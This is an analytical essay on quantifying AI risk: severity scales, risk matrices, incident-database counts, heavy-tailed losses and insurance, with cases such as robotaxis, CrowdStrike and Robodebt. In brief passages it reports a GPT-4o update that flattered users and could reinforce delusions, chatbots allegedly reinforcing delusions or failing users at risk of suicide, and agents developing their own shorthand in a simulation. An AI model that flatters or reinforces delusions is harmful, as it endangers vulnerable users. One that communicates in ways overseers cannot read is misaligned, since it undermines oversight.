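The numbers on a severity scale are *ordinal*, meaning that level 5 is worse than level 4, but the gap between them may differ from the gap between levels 3 and 4. People average the numbers anyway. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calls the result "expected severity", which sounds like expected loss, but the two measures can rank risks quite differently.

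A risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm has the same average level as one with an even chance of causing level 1 or level 5 harm. But if level 3 means a loss of $10 million, level 5 a loss of $100 billion, and level 1 almost nothing, the first risk has an expected loss of $10 million and the second has one of about $50 billion, or 5,000 times as much.

The average can even be higher for the risk with the smaller expected loss. MIT FutureTech illustrates its method with a risk that has a 20% chance of level 1, 30% of level 2, 30% of level 3, 15% of level 4 and 5% of level 5. Its average is 2.55, compared with 3 for the certain level 3 harm. If we assume losses of $100,000 for level 2 and $1 billion for level 4, and keep the others as before, its expected loss is about $5.2 billion, more than 500 times that of the certain harm. The 5% chance of level 5 accounts for 97% of that expected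 loss.

Each level in the money column is roughly 100 times the one below, so averaging levels is like averaging the number of zeros in the loss. The average therefore gives a typical order of magnitude, which is useful when outcomes are similar in size but misleading when a rare extreme accounts for most of the expected loss. In the survey, for example, three risks had the same average level, 3.49, although the experts' average probability of catastrophe ranged from 16.6% to 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues also report the probability of each level, so an analyst can multiply these by a stated loss per level. The loss assumed for level 5 will then largely determine the result, but readers can see that assumption and change it.

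### What a risk matrix can and cannot do

A *risk matrix* is a grid with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other. Each cell has a colour or priority, so a likely, severe hazard ranks above an unlikely, minor one. Organisations use these grids for problems as different as terrorism and highway construction, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts them as a way to express risk, as Ziosi and colleagues note.

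*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the standard criticism. It found that a typical matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and sometimes gives the smaller risk the higher one. Suppose 10% a year is the boundary between two likelihood bands, and the matrix rates both an $8 billion loss and a $200 million loss as "severe". Hazard A has a 9% chance of the larger loss, and hazard B has an 11% chance of the smaller one. The matrix ranks B first because B is in the higher likelihood band, but A's expected loss is $720 million, more than 30 times B's $22 million.

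Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than a random ranking when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. AI risks roughly fit that pattern. A Journal of Petroleum Technology review of 30 papers that promote matrices lists centring bias, people's tendency to avoid the extreme categories, among the known defects of matrices. This bias would hide the events that make the comparison difficult.

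The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018), who defends risk matrices, grants that they mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but finds them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting data. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who tested Cox's concern on data about tainted blood, accept that a matrix can help people discuss which risks are high and which are low. A company could reasonably use a matrix to decide which of its chatbot's faults to examine first, but it should not use one to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on those faults or on preventing a pandemic, because a matrix discards most of the information about the size of the risks that this decision needs.

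### One year, five years or a century

If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is *p* and stays constant, the chance of at least one in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ

A constant risk of 1 in 1,000 a year adds up to about 0.5% over five years and 9.5% over a century. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, so comparing that 10% with one year's losses from deployment failures overstates the catastrophe's likelihood nearly fivefold.

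A longer horizon makes a catastrophe more likely, but it also gives ordinary failures more time to accumulate. If both yearly rates stay constant, both expected losses grow almost in proportion and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the rates change, as in this example, in which every figure is assumed and a catastrophe costs $5 trillion:

| Expected loss | First year | First five years |
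|---|---|---|
| Deployment failures, constant | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Catastrophe, chance starts at 1 in 10,000 and doubles yearly | $0.5 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Catastrophe, chance starts at 4 in 10,000 and halves yearly | $2 billion | $3.9 billion |

The doubling case fits the view that AI capabilities will outpace containment, and the halving case fits the view that companies will learn from their accidents. In both cases, the category that leads in the first year is behind after five years. Losses from deployment failures could also grow as more people use AI, which would give that category more weight over longer periods.

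Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon because it was short enough for experts to draw on visible trends and long enough for AI capabilities to jump. A one-year horizon suits an annual budget but favours harms that are already on record. Over a century, estimates depend on technology that nobody has built yet, and the analyst also has to decide how much weight to give distant harm.

### The weight of future generations

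Economists usually *discount* future money, counting a later dollar as worth less than a dollar today. At 3% a year, a loss of $5 trillion a century from now is worth about $260 billion today, and at 1% about $1.85 trillion. One reason to discount is that people may be richer later, so a dollar will matter less to them. It is much less clear that a later death matters less. In 1928 the mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments merely because they come later.

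Derek Parfit argued for counting future people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and held that killing the last 1% would make a greater difference than killing the first 99%, because it would also end all future generations. About 130 million people are born each year. If extinction prevented an assumed 1,000 years of births at that rate, the loss would be 130 billion future lives and 8 billion present ones, about 17 times the present lives alone. Extinction could then be about 17 times less likely and have the same expected loss as when only present lives are counted.

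Some philosophers reply that a person who never exists has lost nothing. Others accept that future people matter but doubt that anyone can predict effects so far ahead. The second objection seems to me stronger in practice, because the 1,000 years in the calculation is an invented figure and the result is almost proportional to it.

Giving future generations more weight mainly raises the priority of extinction and other permanent losses, such as a dictatorship that nobody can end. It also raises the priority of the slow collapse that Kasirzadeh describes, which can start with ordinary use of AI. It makes less difference to the priority of disasters from which the population would recover. For example, a pandemic that killed 10 million people might hardly change the total number of future people.

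### Signs of a badly chosen scale

An open-ended top level can be too broad. On the five-level scale, a disaster that kills just over 1 million people gets the same rating as human extinction, which would kill about 8,000 times as many. An analyst who cares about that difference needs more levels at the top or an estimate of the number of deaths. The bottom level can also be too broad. In MIT's tracker, "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of the relevant type, so the number of negligible incidents is a poor measure of how often small harm occurs.

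Another sign of a faulty scale is that raters have to improvise. The survey included possible harm to AI systems themselves, but none of the ten columns covered it. The instructions told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which they found difficult. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. Wide disagreement between raters who have read the same facts also points to a fault in the scale, usually a vaguely described level.

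The most useful check is to move a threshold and rate the risks again. Saeri and colleagues caution that small changes to their level descriptions could move individual risks across the 10% line they use for comparison. If lowering the minimum loss that counts as catastrophic from $100 billion to $50 billion changes which risk ranks first, the ranking depends on the choice of threshold, and the analyst should compare the estimated deaths and dollars directly.

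## Estimating deployment failures from incident records

After choosing a measure of harm, an analyst must estimate how often deployment failures happen and how much harm they cause. Public records of past incidents are the obvious place to start. They are good evidence of the kinds of harm that occur but poor evidence of how often, so most of the work is correcting for what the records leave out.

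### How a press report becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database depends on people who submit published reports, mostly news articles, and on editors who turn these into entries. Under the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a report must describe a specific event in which somebody was harmed or nearly harmed. The AI system must also pass the but-for test, meaning that the harm or near miss would not have happened without it. If the database already covers the event, editors add the new report to the existing entry, and they do the same with reports of later lawsuits or official responses. The database had collected 6,173 reports as of May 2026, or roughly four per incident (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

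These rules affect any count of incidents. The editors record public allegations without judging whether they are true. They leave out routine inconvenience and, usually, wrong chatbot answers that nobody relied on. Many small failures would therefore be missing even if reporters covered every one. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a flailing robot, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The database is therefore of little use for estimating how often built-in safeguards work.

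Each entry also adds one to the total, regardless of how much harm it describes. In the batch that Atherton published in August 2026, one entry covers a man in Indore who lost about $2,000 to a cloned voice. Another covers Discord's reported wrongful ban of more than 8,000 users, and a third covers a platform used by scam networks with $75 million in proceeds.

### The latest totals

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the database's yearly count of incidents stayed under 100 until 2022, then reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a 55% rise from 2024 to 2025. By the end of July 2026, the database's entry numbers had reached 1618.

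The OECD's incident monitor counts far more incidents than the AI Incident Database because it uses software to gather them from news in many languages. It averaged 326 incidents a month over the six months to January 2026, a rate of about 3,900 a year and nearly 11 times the database's count for 2025. The database's human editors work more slowly and keep better records, but Stanford HAI warns that their coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases.

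OECD (2025) gives a running total of about 17,000 incidents and hazards combined. One entry, for example, is a study in which AI agents developed their own shorthand in a simulated environment. OECD (2025) also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to attract more media attention. News about AI has therefore grown faster than news about its failures, and a rising count of incidents may partly reflect more journalists covering AI.

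### The 148 entries added from May to July 2026

Atherton sorted the new entries into ten groups:

| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political and civic influence operations | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy, press and other formal records | 19 |
| Robots, vehicles and other physical systems | 18 |
| Synthetic sexual images and related abuse | 12 |
| Other synthetic media, privacy and reputation cases | 12 |
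| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 11 |
| Public-sector power, civil rights and automated decisions | 8 |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Four of the groups (scams, influence operations, sexual images and other synthetic media) consist mainly of cases where people used AI to fake a voice, an image or a video. Together they have 76 entries, or 51% of the batch. These cases are deployment failures in the broad sense but not in a stricter one, since the tool did what its user wanted. They belong in a government's estimate of how much harm ordinary AI does, but a company should exclude them when estimating how often its own product will go wrong.

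The division is approximate. The influence group includes a report that Gemini and Grok misidentified a real photograph of a graveyard, which is a product failure. The cybersecurity group, which is outside the 76, includes a ransomware operator who deliberately used a language model. An analyst who needs an exact split has to read each entry.

Atherton also warns against treating the groups as measures of how often each harm occurs, because they partly reflect what he chose to research. For example, reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to work backwards through the local press, and 14 of the 25 influence entries concern Kosovo.

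The dates cause a similar problem, because the batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021 and a complaint about petrol prices from 2022. An earlier batch, which Atherton published in February 2026, had 108 entries for the three months to the end of January. The editors therefore processed 37% more cases for the later batch, which could have happened without any change in the number of failures.

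### Classification by language model

The MIT AI Incident Tracker draws all its cases from the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the reports on each incident and assigns a type of risk, a cause and a severity. MIT reports 1,600 classified incidents and cautions that voluntary reporting biases the sample.

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, sort a 10 June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents by type. Malicious actors account for 567 of them, or 38%. System failures and limitations account for 314, discrimination and toxic content for 243, and misinformation for 196. The remaining 178 involve privacy and security, problems in how people interact with AI, and social or environmental harm.

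According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the Tracker, the share of incidents that someone caused on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a system's lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents. The number of capability and robustness failures could have risen even as their share fell, so these figures don't show that products have become more reliable. For example, if failures rose from 60 to 100 while scams rose from 40 to 300, the share of failures would drop from 60% to 25%.

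Severity ratings are the Tracker's weakest part. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. They used the same instructions as the language model and rated each incident for ten kinds of harm, which gave 100 pairs of severity ratings. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The measure penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so the low score does not come only from reviewers choosing neighbouring levels. However, the measure can also be low when most ratings are identical, and most incidents do no harm of most kinds.

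The reviewers then settled their differences, and the researchers compared eight language models with the agreed ratings. Several models matched or beat the human score on severity, but this is a low bar, since a model can reach it and still often disagree with the agreed rating. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the same answer in 94% of repeated runs, though that answer could still be wrong. The researchers also improved their instructions for classifying incidents by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, but they reported success on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them. They plan a larger study with separate test cases.

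Some of the severity ratings may be too high. Giudici and colleagues found ten incidents with the top rating for direct financial harm, which starts at $100 billion on the expert survey's version of the severity scale. The Tracker may set a lower threshold, but ten AI incidents with losses near that size would be well known, so an analyst should check those ten files before using their ratings.

### Borrowing methods from public health

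Health agencies have long tracked epidemics using incomplete case counts, which depend on how many people fall ill, how many take a test and how quickly laboratories report. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They correct incident counts for reporting delays, amount of use and swings in media attention. They then try to place each type of incident in one of six phases, which run from no evidence of harm, through rare cases and rapid expansion, to a persistent problem that may or may not be under control, and then to rare cases with effective safeguards.

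They tested the approach on self-driving cars because California requires companies that test such cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The press-based record had 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. Its correlation with the official collision reports from 2019 onwards was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, which suggests that press reports do not track the underlying problem well. Allowing for late press coverage did not improve the match much. The researchers also assigned phases to each record separately, and the two sets of phases agreed in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance.

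Abraham and colleagues also divided the press-reported incidents by miles driven. The raw count stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024 while the rate per mile declined, which they take as a sign that the reports are explained by more driving rather than worse driving. However, the decline was not statistically significant. If the true rate were constant, a trend at least that strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time.

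There is no official count of how much deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) are used, so Abraham and colleagues estimated use from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After adjusting 296 incidents for this estimate and for Google searches, they found a lasting jump in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The jump persisted when they varied their model's settings. But a project's popularity among programmers is a very indirect measure of what fraudsters do with it. Their explanation for the jump is also doubtful, because they link it to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, which both came out in 2023, after the jump.

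They conclude that statistics alone cannot establish the phase and that experts should decide, using the statistics as one input. Their demonstration is suggestive at best, because they reasoned through the self-driving case themselves rather than convening an independent panel. Their concern about careless claims is easier to support. Four days after the database's blog described deepfake fraud as a "default business model", The Guardian reported that a "study" had found it on an industrial scale.

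### Three corrections to a count

The first correction to incident counts is for *exposure*, the amount of use over which failures occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Ten failures are a serious problem in a thousand conversations but not in a billion. The second correction is for under-reporting, since only some failures are recorded. The third is for Paul Bloom's baseline, the harm that people or older software would have done in the same job.

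All three fit into one formula:

extra failures = *R* / *r* − *E* × *b*

Here *R* is the number of recorded failures, *r* the share of all failures that are recorded, *E* the exposure, and *b* the rate at which the alternative would have failed. If the failures differ in size, the analyst has to do the calculation separately for each size or replace the counts with losses.

The same number of complaints can come from a chatbot that is better or worse than the staff it replaced, depending on how many wrong answers lead to complaints. Suppose an airline's chatbot holds 10 million conversations a year and the airline records 40 complaints about wrong fares. Suppose also that clerks would have given a wrong answer in 3 of every 1,000 conversations, or 30,000 in total. If 1 wrong answer in 500 leads to a complaint, the chatbot gave 20,000 wrong answers, 10,000 fewer than the clerks would have.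 If only 1 in 1,000 does, the chatbot gave 40,000, which is 10,000 more.

The airline could settle the matter without complaints by checking random samples of conversations and of its clerks' calls. Outsiders rarely have that option, which is why they so often use public incident records.

### Robotaxis

This method works best for robotaxis, because operators know how far their cars have driven and US regulators require them to report crashes. Researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have published comparisons with human drivers in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention. In the first, which covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver, Kusano and colleagues found 0.6 crashes with reported injuries per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas.

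Their 2025 follow-up covered 56.7 million miles. Compared with human drivers, the rate was 85% lower for crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% lower for crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% lower for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

Correcting for under-reporting matters most here for the human crash rate. The US road safety regulator estimates that the police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. Comparing Waymo's mandatory reports with raw police records would make human drivers look safer than they are, so the researchers adjusted the human crash rate upwards.

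The results have limits. The researchers work for Waymo, although outsiders can check the crash reports. The comparison covered ordinary streets, not motorways. Waymo's mileage is also too small to reveal more than very little about death rates. Roughly 1.3 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so only about 0.7 deaths would be expected over that mileage even with human drivers. Zero deaths or one would be consistent with a car that was much safer than a human driver or somewhat more dangerous. The findings also apply to only one operator. The Chinese city of Zhuzhou suspended another company's robotaxis after one struck two pedestrians.

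Incident records are still useful because they show kinds of failure that crash rates miss. At least nine of the 18 physical-system entries in Atherton's batch involve robotaxis. In one case a Waymo car reportedly obstructed an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, and in others cars drove onto light-rail tracks or into a flooded road. Blocking an ambulance could lead to a death without any collision. A full comparison would have to include such events and how often human drivers cause them.

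### Chatbots and self-harm

Failure rates are much harder to estimate from the chatbot cases. Of the 11 entries in Atherton's chatbot group, most concern violence or threats against other people. The self-harm cases include the suicide of a web developer in Montreal, after OpenAI allegedly failed to intervene in earlier conversations, and a suicide attempt by a man in California whose delusions a model allegedly reinforced. These allegations about individual conversations are serious, but two cases are too few to establish a rate.

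OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company claimed about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. This figure measures exposure rather than harm, since it counts people who expressed such thoughts to a chatbot, and many of them would have had those thoughts anyway. Some may have received help they would not have found elsewhere, and others may have received a reply that made things worse.

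OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for its predecessor. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million to get 108,000 failures a week would be meaningless, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and because a reply that falls short of the company's standard does not necessarily cause harm.

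The baseline suicide rate is the largest obstacle. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users died by suicide at the same rate, which is only an assumption, there would be about 72,000 such deaths a year even if the product had no effect. Many of these people would have used it shortly before their death. A family or a journalist could therefore find troubling conversations in many cases, whether or not the chatbot had contributed to any of the deaths.

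By the same calculation, the chatbot would cause about 720 additional deaths a year if it raised the risk among its users by 1%, and prevent as many if it lowered the risk by 1%. Either effect could go unnoticed, because nobody could distinguish them by counting press reports. Researchers would need to compare similar people with and without access to the chatbot, or follow outcomes as a company introduces a new safeguard to some users before others. Until such evidence exists, the range of estimates for the net effect has to include both harm and benefit.

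Individual cases are still useful. A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged someone in danger, and a company can fix that behaviour without knowing how many deaths it caused.

### A worked estimate

To estimate the total number of deployment failures, an analyst can start from the 362 incidents recorded in 2025. In the 2026 batch, 72 of 148 incidents met the strict definition. If the same share of the 2025 incidents did, the count would be about 176. This estimate is already rough, given the editor's warning about the groups.

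The share of failures that reach the database is unknown, but a range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 is reasonable. The OECD monitor's count suggests that press coverage alone contains about ten times as many incidents as the database. A survey reported by Stanford HAI found that 8% of organisations had AI incidents in 2025, and half of those had between three and five. Applied to an assumed 100,000 organisations, the 8% rate would give at least 8,000 incidents, or 22 times the database's count. That estimate excludes small failures that no organisation notices.

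The calculation also needs a cost per failure. Assume that a recorded failure costs $500,000 on average. Unrecorded failures are probably smaller, because journalists prefer serious cases, so one column of the table assumes $5,000 each. The other shows what happens if the analyst simply applies the recorded average to everything:

| Share recorded (assumed) | Failures a year | Total loss if unrecorded failures cost $5,000 | Total loss if they cost $500,000 |
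|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,760 | $96 million | $880 million |
| 1 in 100 | 17,600 | $175 million | $8.8 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 176,000 | $967 million | $88 billion |

If unrecorded failures are small, a hundredfold uncertainty about the reporting rate produces only a tenfold range in estimated losses. Assuming instead that each unrecorded failure causes the same loss as the average recorded one raises the estimate by a factor of 9 in the first row and 91 in the last. The size of unrecorded failures therefore matters as much as their number, but it usually gets less attention.

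The table has no baseline for the losses that people or older software would have caused anyway. If we also assume they would have caused half of these losses, the range in the third column falls to between $48 million and $484 million. Including scams and other deliberate misuse would roughly double the number of incidents and could more than double the losses. The table also omits rare extreme losses, which an average of ordinary cases would miss, and harm that has no price.

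Comparing two lists of incidents is one way to narrow the range. Biologists use this method to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count patients. Suppose one list has 200 incidents, a second has 500, and 50 appear on both. The second list includes a quarter of the incidents on the first. If it includes the same share of all incidents, the total is 500 divided by a quarter, or 2,000. The method requires the lists to be independent, which they are not if both draw on the press. A widely reported incident is likely to appear on both lists and an unreported one on neither, so the overlap is too large and the estimated total too low. A better second list would come from a source that does not depend on journalists, such as insurance claims, hospital records or complaints made to companies.

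## Estimating the worst deployment failures

Even a complete count of past incidents would understate the risk from deployment failures if the worst ones have not happened yet. A chatbot that misquotes fares costs an airline a few hundred dollars per error, but a fault in a model that thousands of companies use could cost all of them money on the same day. An analyst therefore has to estimate how quickly failures become rarer as they get larger, and most of the evidence for this comes from other technologies.

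### Heavy-tailed losses

Losses are *heavy-tailed* when a few extreme events make up much of the total. People's heights are not heavy-tailed, because the tallest person in a stadium adds almost nothing to the crowd's combined height. Wealth is, because one billionaire can own more than everyone else in the stadium together. The usual model is the *Pareto distribution*, in which the probability that a loss exceeds *x* is

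(*m* / *x*)ᵃ

where *m* is the smallest loss the model covers and *a* is an exponent that sets how quickly large losses become rare. At *a* = 2, a loss ten times as large is 100 times as rare. At *a* = 1 it is only ten times as rare, so losses between $10 million and $100 million add up to as much in the long run as losses between $1 million and $10 million.

If *a* is greater than 1, the largest events, making up a fraction *p* of the total, account for a share *p*^(1 − 1/*a*) of all losses. This is because a fraction *u* of events have losses above *m* × *u*^(−1/*a*). Integrating this expression from *u* = 0 to *u* = *p* and dividing by its integral from *u* = 0 to *u* = 1 gives the share. The largest 1% of events account for 10% of losses at *a* = 2, 22% at *a* = 1.5 and about 66% at *a* = 1.1.

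The exponent matters even if the average loss stays the same. The earlier estimate used 176 recorded failures a year and assumed an average cost of $500,000. At *a* = 2, a failure costing more than $100 million happens about once in 900 years, and such failures account for 0.25% of long-run losses. At *a* = 1.1, they happen about once in 27 years and account for 46%. Ten years of records would then have a 69% chance of containing no failure that large, and the average loss in such a record would be about $270,000 instead of $500,000.

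Real losses rarely follow a Pareto distribution over their whole range, so insurers often model the largest ones separately. They choose a high threshold and describe the excess *y* above it with the *generalised Pareto distribution*, in which the probability of a larger excess is

(1 + *ξy*/*β*)^(−1/*ξ*)

Here *β* sets the scale and *ξ* the heaviness of the tail. For a heavy tail, *ξ* equals 1/*a*. The method rests on a theorem from the 1970s, which Chen and Wang (2024) summarise in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*. If the distribution of excesses over a threshold settles into a stable shape as the threshold rises, that shape is a generalised Pareto distribution. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) applies this model to a large industry data set of cyber losses.

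Chen and Wang also collect published estimates of the exponent. The table gives some of them, along with a range for marine insurance converted from *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025).

| Type of loss | Estimated exponent *a* |
|---|---|
| Cyber incidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Detected fraud in firms | 0.65 |
| Operational losses at banks | 0.7 to 1.2 |
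| Marine liability claims | 0.9 to 1.25 |

At an exponent of 1 or below, the model's average loss is infinite and the formula for the top share no longer works. Real losses cannot be infinite, because the world's wealth is finite, but the average then depends mainly on the largest loss that could occur. Suppose *a* is 0.65 and the smallest loss is $100,000. The average is about $7 million if losses are capped at $1 billion, and about $36 million if they are capped at $100 billion. We cannot tell from records of smaller losses which cap is right.

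Nobody has measured the exponent for AI losses. Cyber incidents are probably the closest match in the table, since they also involve software that many organisations share. But a company that uses AI only to draft emails could lose much less than one that uses it to transfer money.

### Shared models and the CrowdStrike outage

Many products depend on the same few models, which is one reason to expect heavy tails. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 to an AI fault. If the faults are independent, total losses average $10 million a year and fall between $8 million and $12 million in most years. If every fault comes from one shared model and hits all the companies at once, each year they have a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. The expected loss is the same, but there is about a 90% chance that ten years of records would show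 no losses.

An insurer cannot remove this risk by finding more clients. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show that the variance of the average loss per client approaches

*q*(1 − *q*)(*S* − *I*)²

as the number of clients grows. Here *q* is the probability of a shared failure, *S* the expected loss per client when one happens, and *I* the expected loss per client otherwise. With the figures above, the standard deviation stays near $10,000 per client, ten times the expected loss.

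The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is the best-measured example from ordinary software. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to its customers' computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). These were under 1% of Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks.

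Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. About a quarter of them were disrupted, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), so the average loss was roughly $44 million per affected company. Airlines lost an average of $143 million each and manufacturers $6 million. The total cost to the US economy was higher, perhaps tens of billions of dollars. The outage involved no attacker, and the software caused this damage without any unusual capability.

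AI suppliers are similarly concentrated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for an AI insurance market, reports that three companies provide the models for more than 80% of deployments. In a small example of a fault that reaches many users at once, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2025 to be more agreeable, then withdrew the change about a week later because the updated model flattered users and could reinforce their delusions.

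But not every failure at a shared supplier affects all of its customers. Trout and colleagues point out that each supplier runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup from another supplier. A backup works well when a model goes offline, but it helps less when the model keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

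### Automated decisions and Robodebt

A mistake can also become very large when software repeats it without a human check. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The scheme often spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, although entitlement depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight.

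A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits. The government would then demand repayment, and she would have to prove that she did not owe it. Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year, but the automated scheme raised about that many a week at its height.

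The Australian government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people. The average debt was only about A$4,000, but the same error recurred so often that the total was large. That total doesn't include harms such as those a royal commission heard about from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The calculation was simple arithmetic, and officials kept using it despite doubts about its legality. A fairly simple system also did severe harm in the Dutch childcare benefits affair.

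Human clerks make mistakes too, but their mistakes vary, and one clerk may catch what another missed. An automated rule makes the same mistake in every similar case until someone changes it. Language models could extend this problem to decisions that were once too complicated to automate, such as judging a medical report or a written appeal. They might also catch errors that a crude formula cannot, so their effect on the worst failures depends on whether affected people can get a prompt human review.

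### Cascades and NotPetya

The third route to a very large loss is a failure that spreads from one organisation to the next. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid malicious software, later named NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian tax accounting program. The software exploited a known flaw in Windows and used a password-stealing tool called Mimikatz, so it could reach even computers without the flaw (Columbia SIPA, 2022). It spread far beyond Ukraine and stopped production at the drug company Merck, which lost $300 million in a single quarter.

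Estimates of the total vary widely. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an early count of $1.2 billion among companies that had reported losses. The usual figure, which the security vendor Aviatrix repeats, is more than $10 billion and comes from a White House estimate.

The damage is hard to estimate partly because it spread beyond the infected companies. In *Pirates without borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) studied those companies' customers and found that disruption along the supply chain amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. An analyst who counts only the losses of the organisation where a failure began could therefore miss most of the harm.

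NotPetya is a precedent for how far a failure can spread once it starts, but not for how often AI systems fail by accident, because it was an attack. AI products also have long supply chains, and Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each company usually sees only its own part. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report on her, though each component may work as its maker intended. The example is plausible, but they offer no figures for how often such chains occur or how much harm they do.

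### How insurers work without loss data

Insurers have to price AI failures before they have a long record of claims. They can borrow a loss distribution from a similar activity. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse that replaces conventional robots with AI-driven ones. The analyst starts with the record of the conventional robots, adds a small probability *ε* of an extreme failure drawn from a generalised Pareto distribution, and revises the estimates as real data arrive.

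Until then, estimates of the tail depend on judgement. Suppose an ordinary failure costs $10,000 on average, 1 failure in 10,000 is extreme, and *β* is $50 million. If *ξ* is 0.5, an extreme failure costs $100 million on average, which raises the overall average to about $20,000. If *ξ* is 0.9, an extreme failure costs $500 million on average, and the overall average is about $60,000. An expert would have little evidence for choosing between the two values.

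A second approach is to simulate failures. Perrier models each stage of a process separately and links the stages with *copulas*, formulas that set how often bad outcomes occur together. A computer then draws thousands of random cases and counts how many exceed a given loss. A lack of data limits this approach too. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) acknowledges that there are too few past AI catastrophes to estimate how strongly extreme losses are linked, so modellers have to use figures from cloud outages and similar events.

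Xu and colleagues simulated losses from AI agents in more detail. They priced each task by the customer, the assets at stake and the agent's recorded actions. This cut the average pricing error on their simulated portfolio from about $17,700 to $569 per task. They also used 1,000 real records of coding agents to test controls that interrupt an agent before a risky action, and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%. But they calculated the losses with their own rules because, as they acknowledge, there are no completed claim histories for AI agents yet. The results show that the method works if those rules are right, but they don't show how large real losses will be.

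Insurers can also limit how much of the most extreme losses they cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the 461 combinations on which insurers had taken some public position, they claimed to cover 243, excluded 91 and left 127 unclear. These figures rely partly on marketing material, so actual contracts may cover less. No product covered the combined losses of many clients after one model fails, and the two AI liability policies with stated limits pay at most $25 million and $50 million.

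The limits and exclusions that protect insurers also make claims records understate losses. If a company with a $50 million policy limit loses $5 billion, the claims record shows a $50 million loss. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover at most 10% to 20% of the CrowdStrike losses it estimated. Even so, CyberCube, a risk modelling company cited by Cybersecurity Dive, thought the outage might be the worst single loss in about 20 years of cyber insurance.

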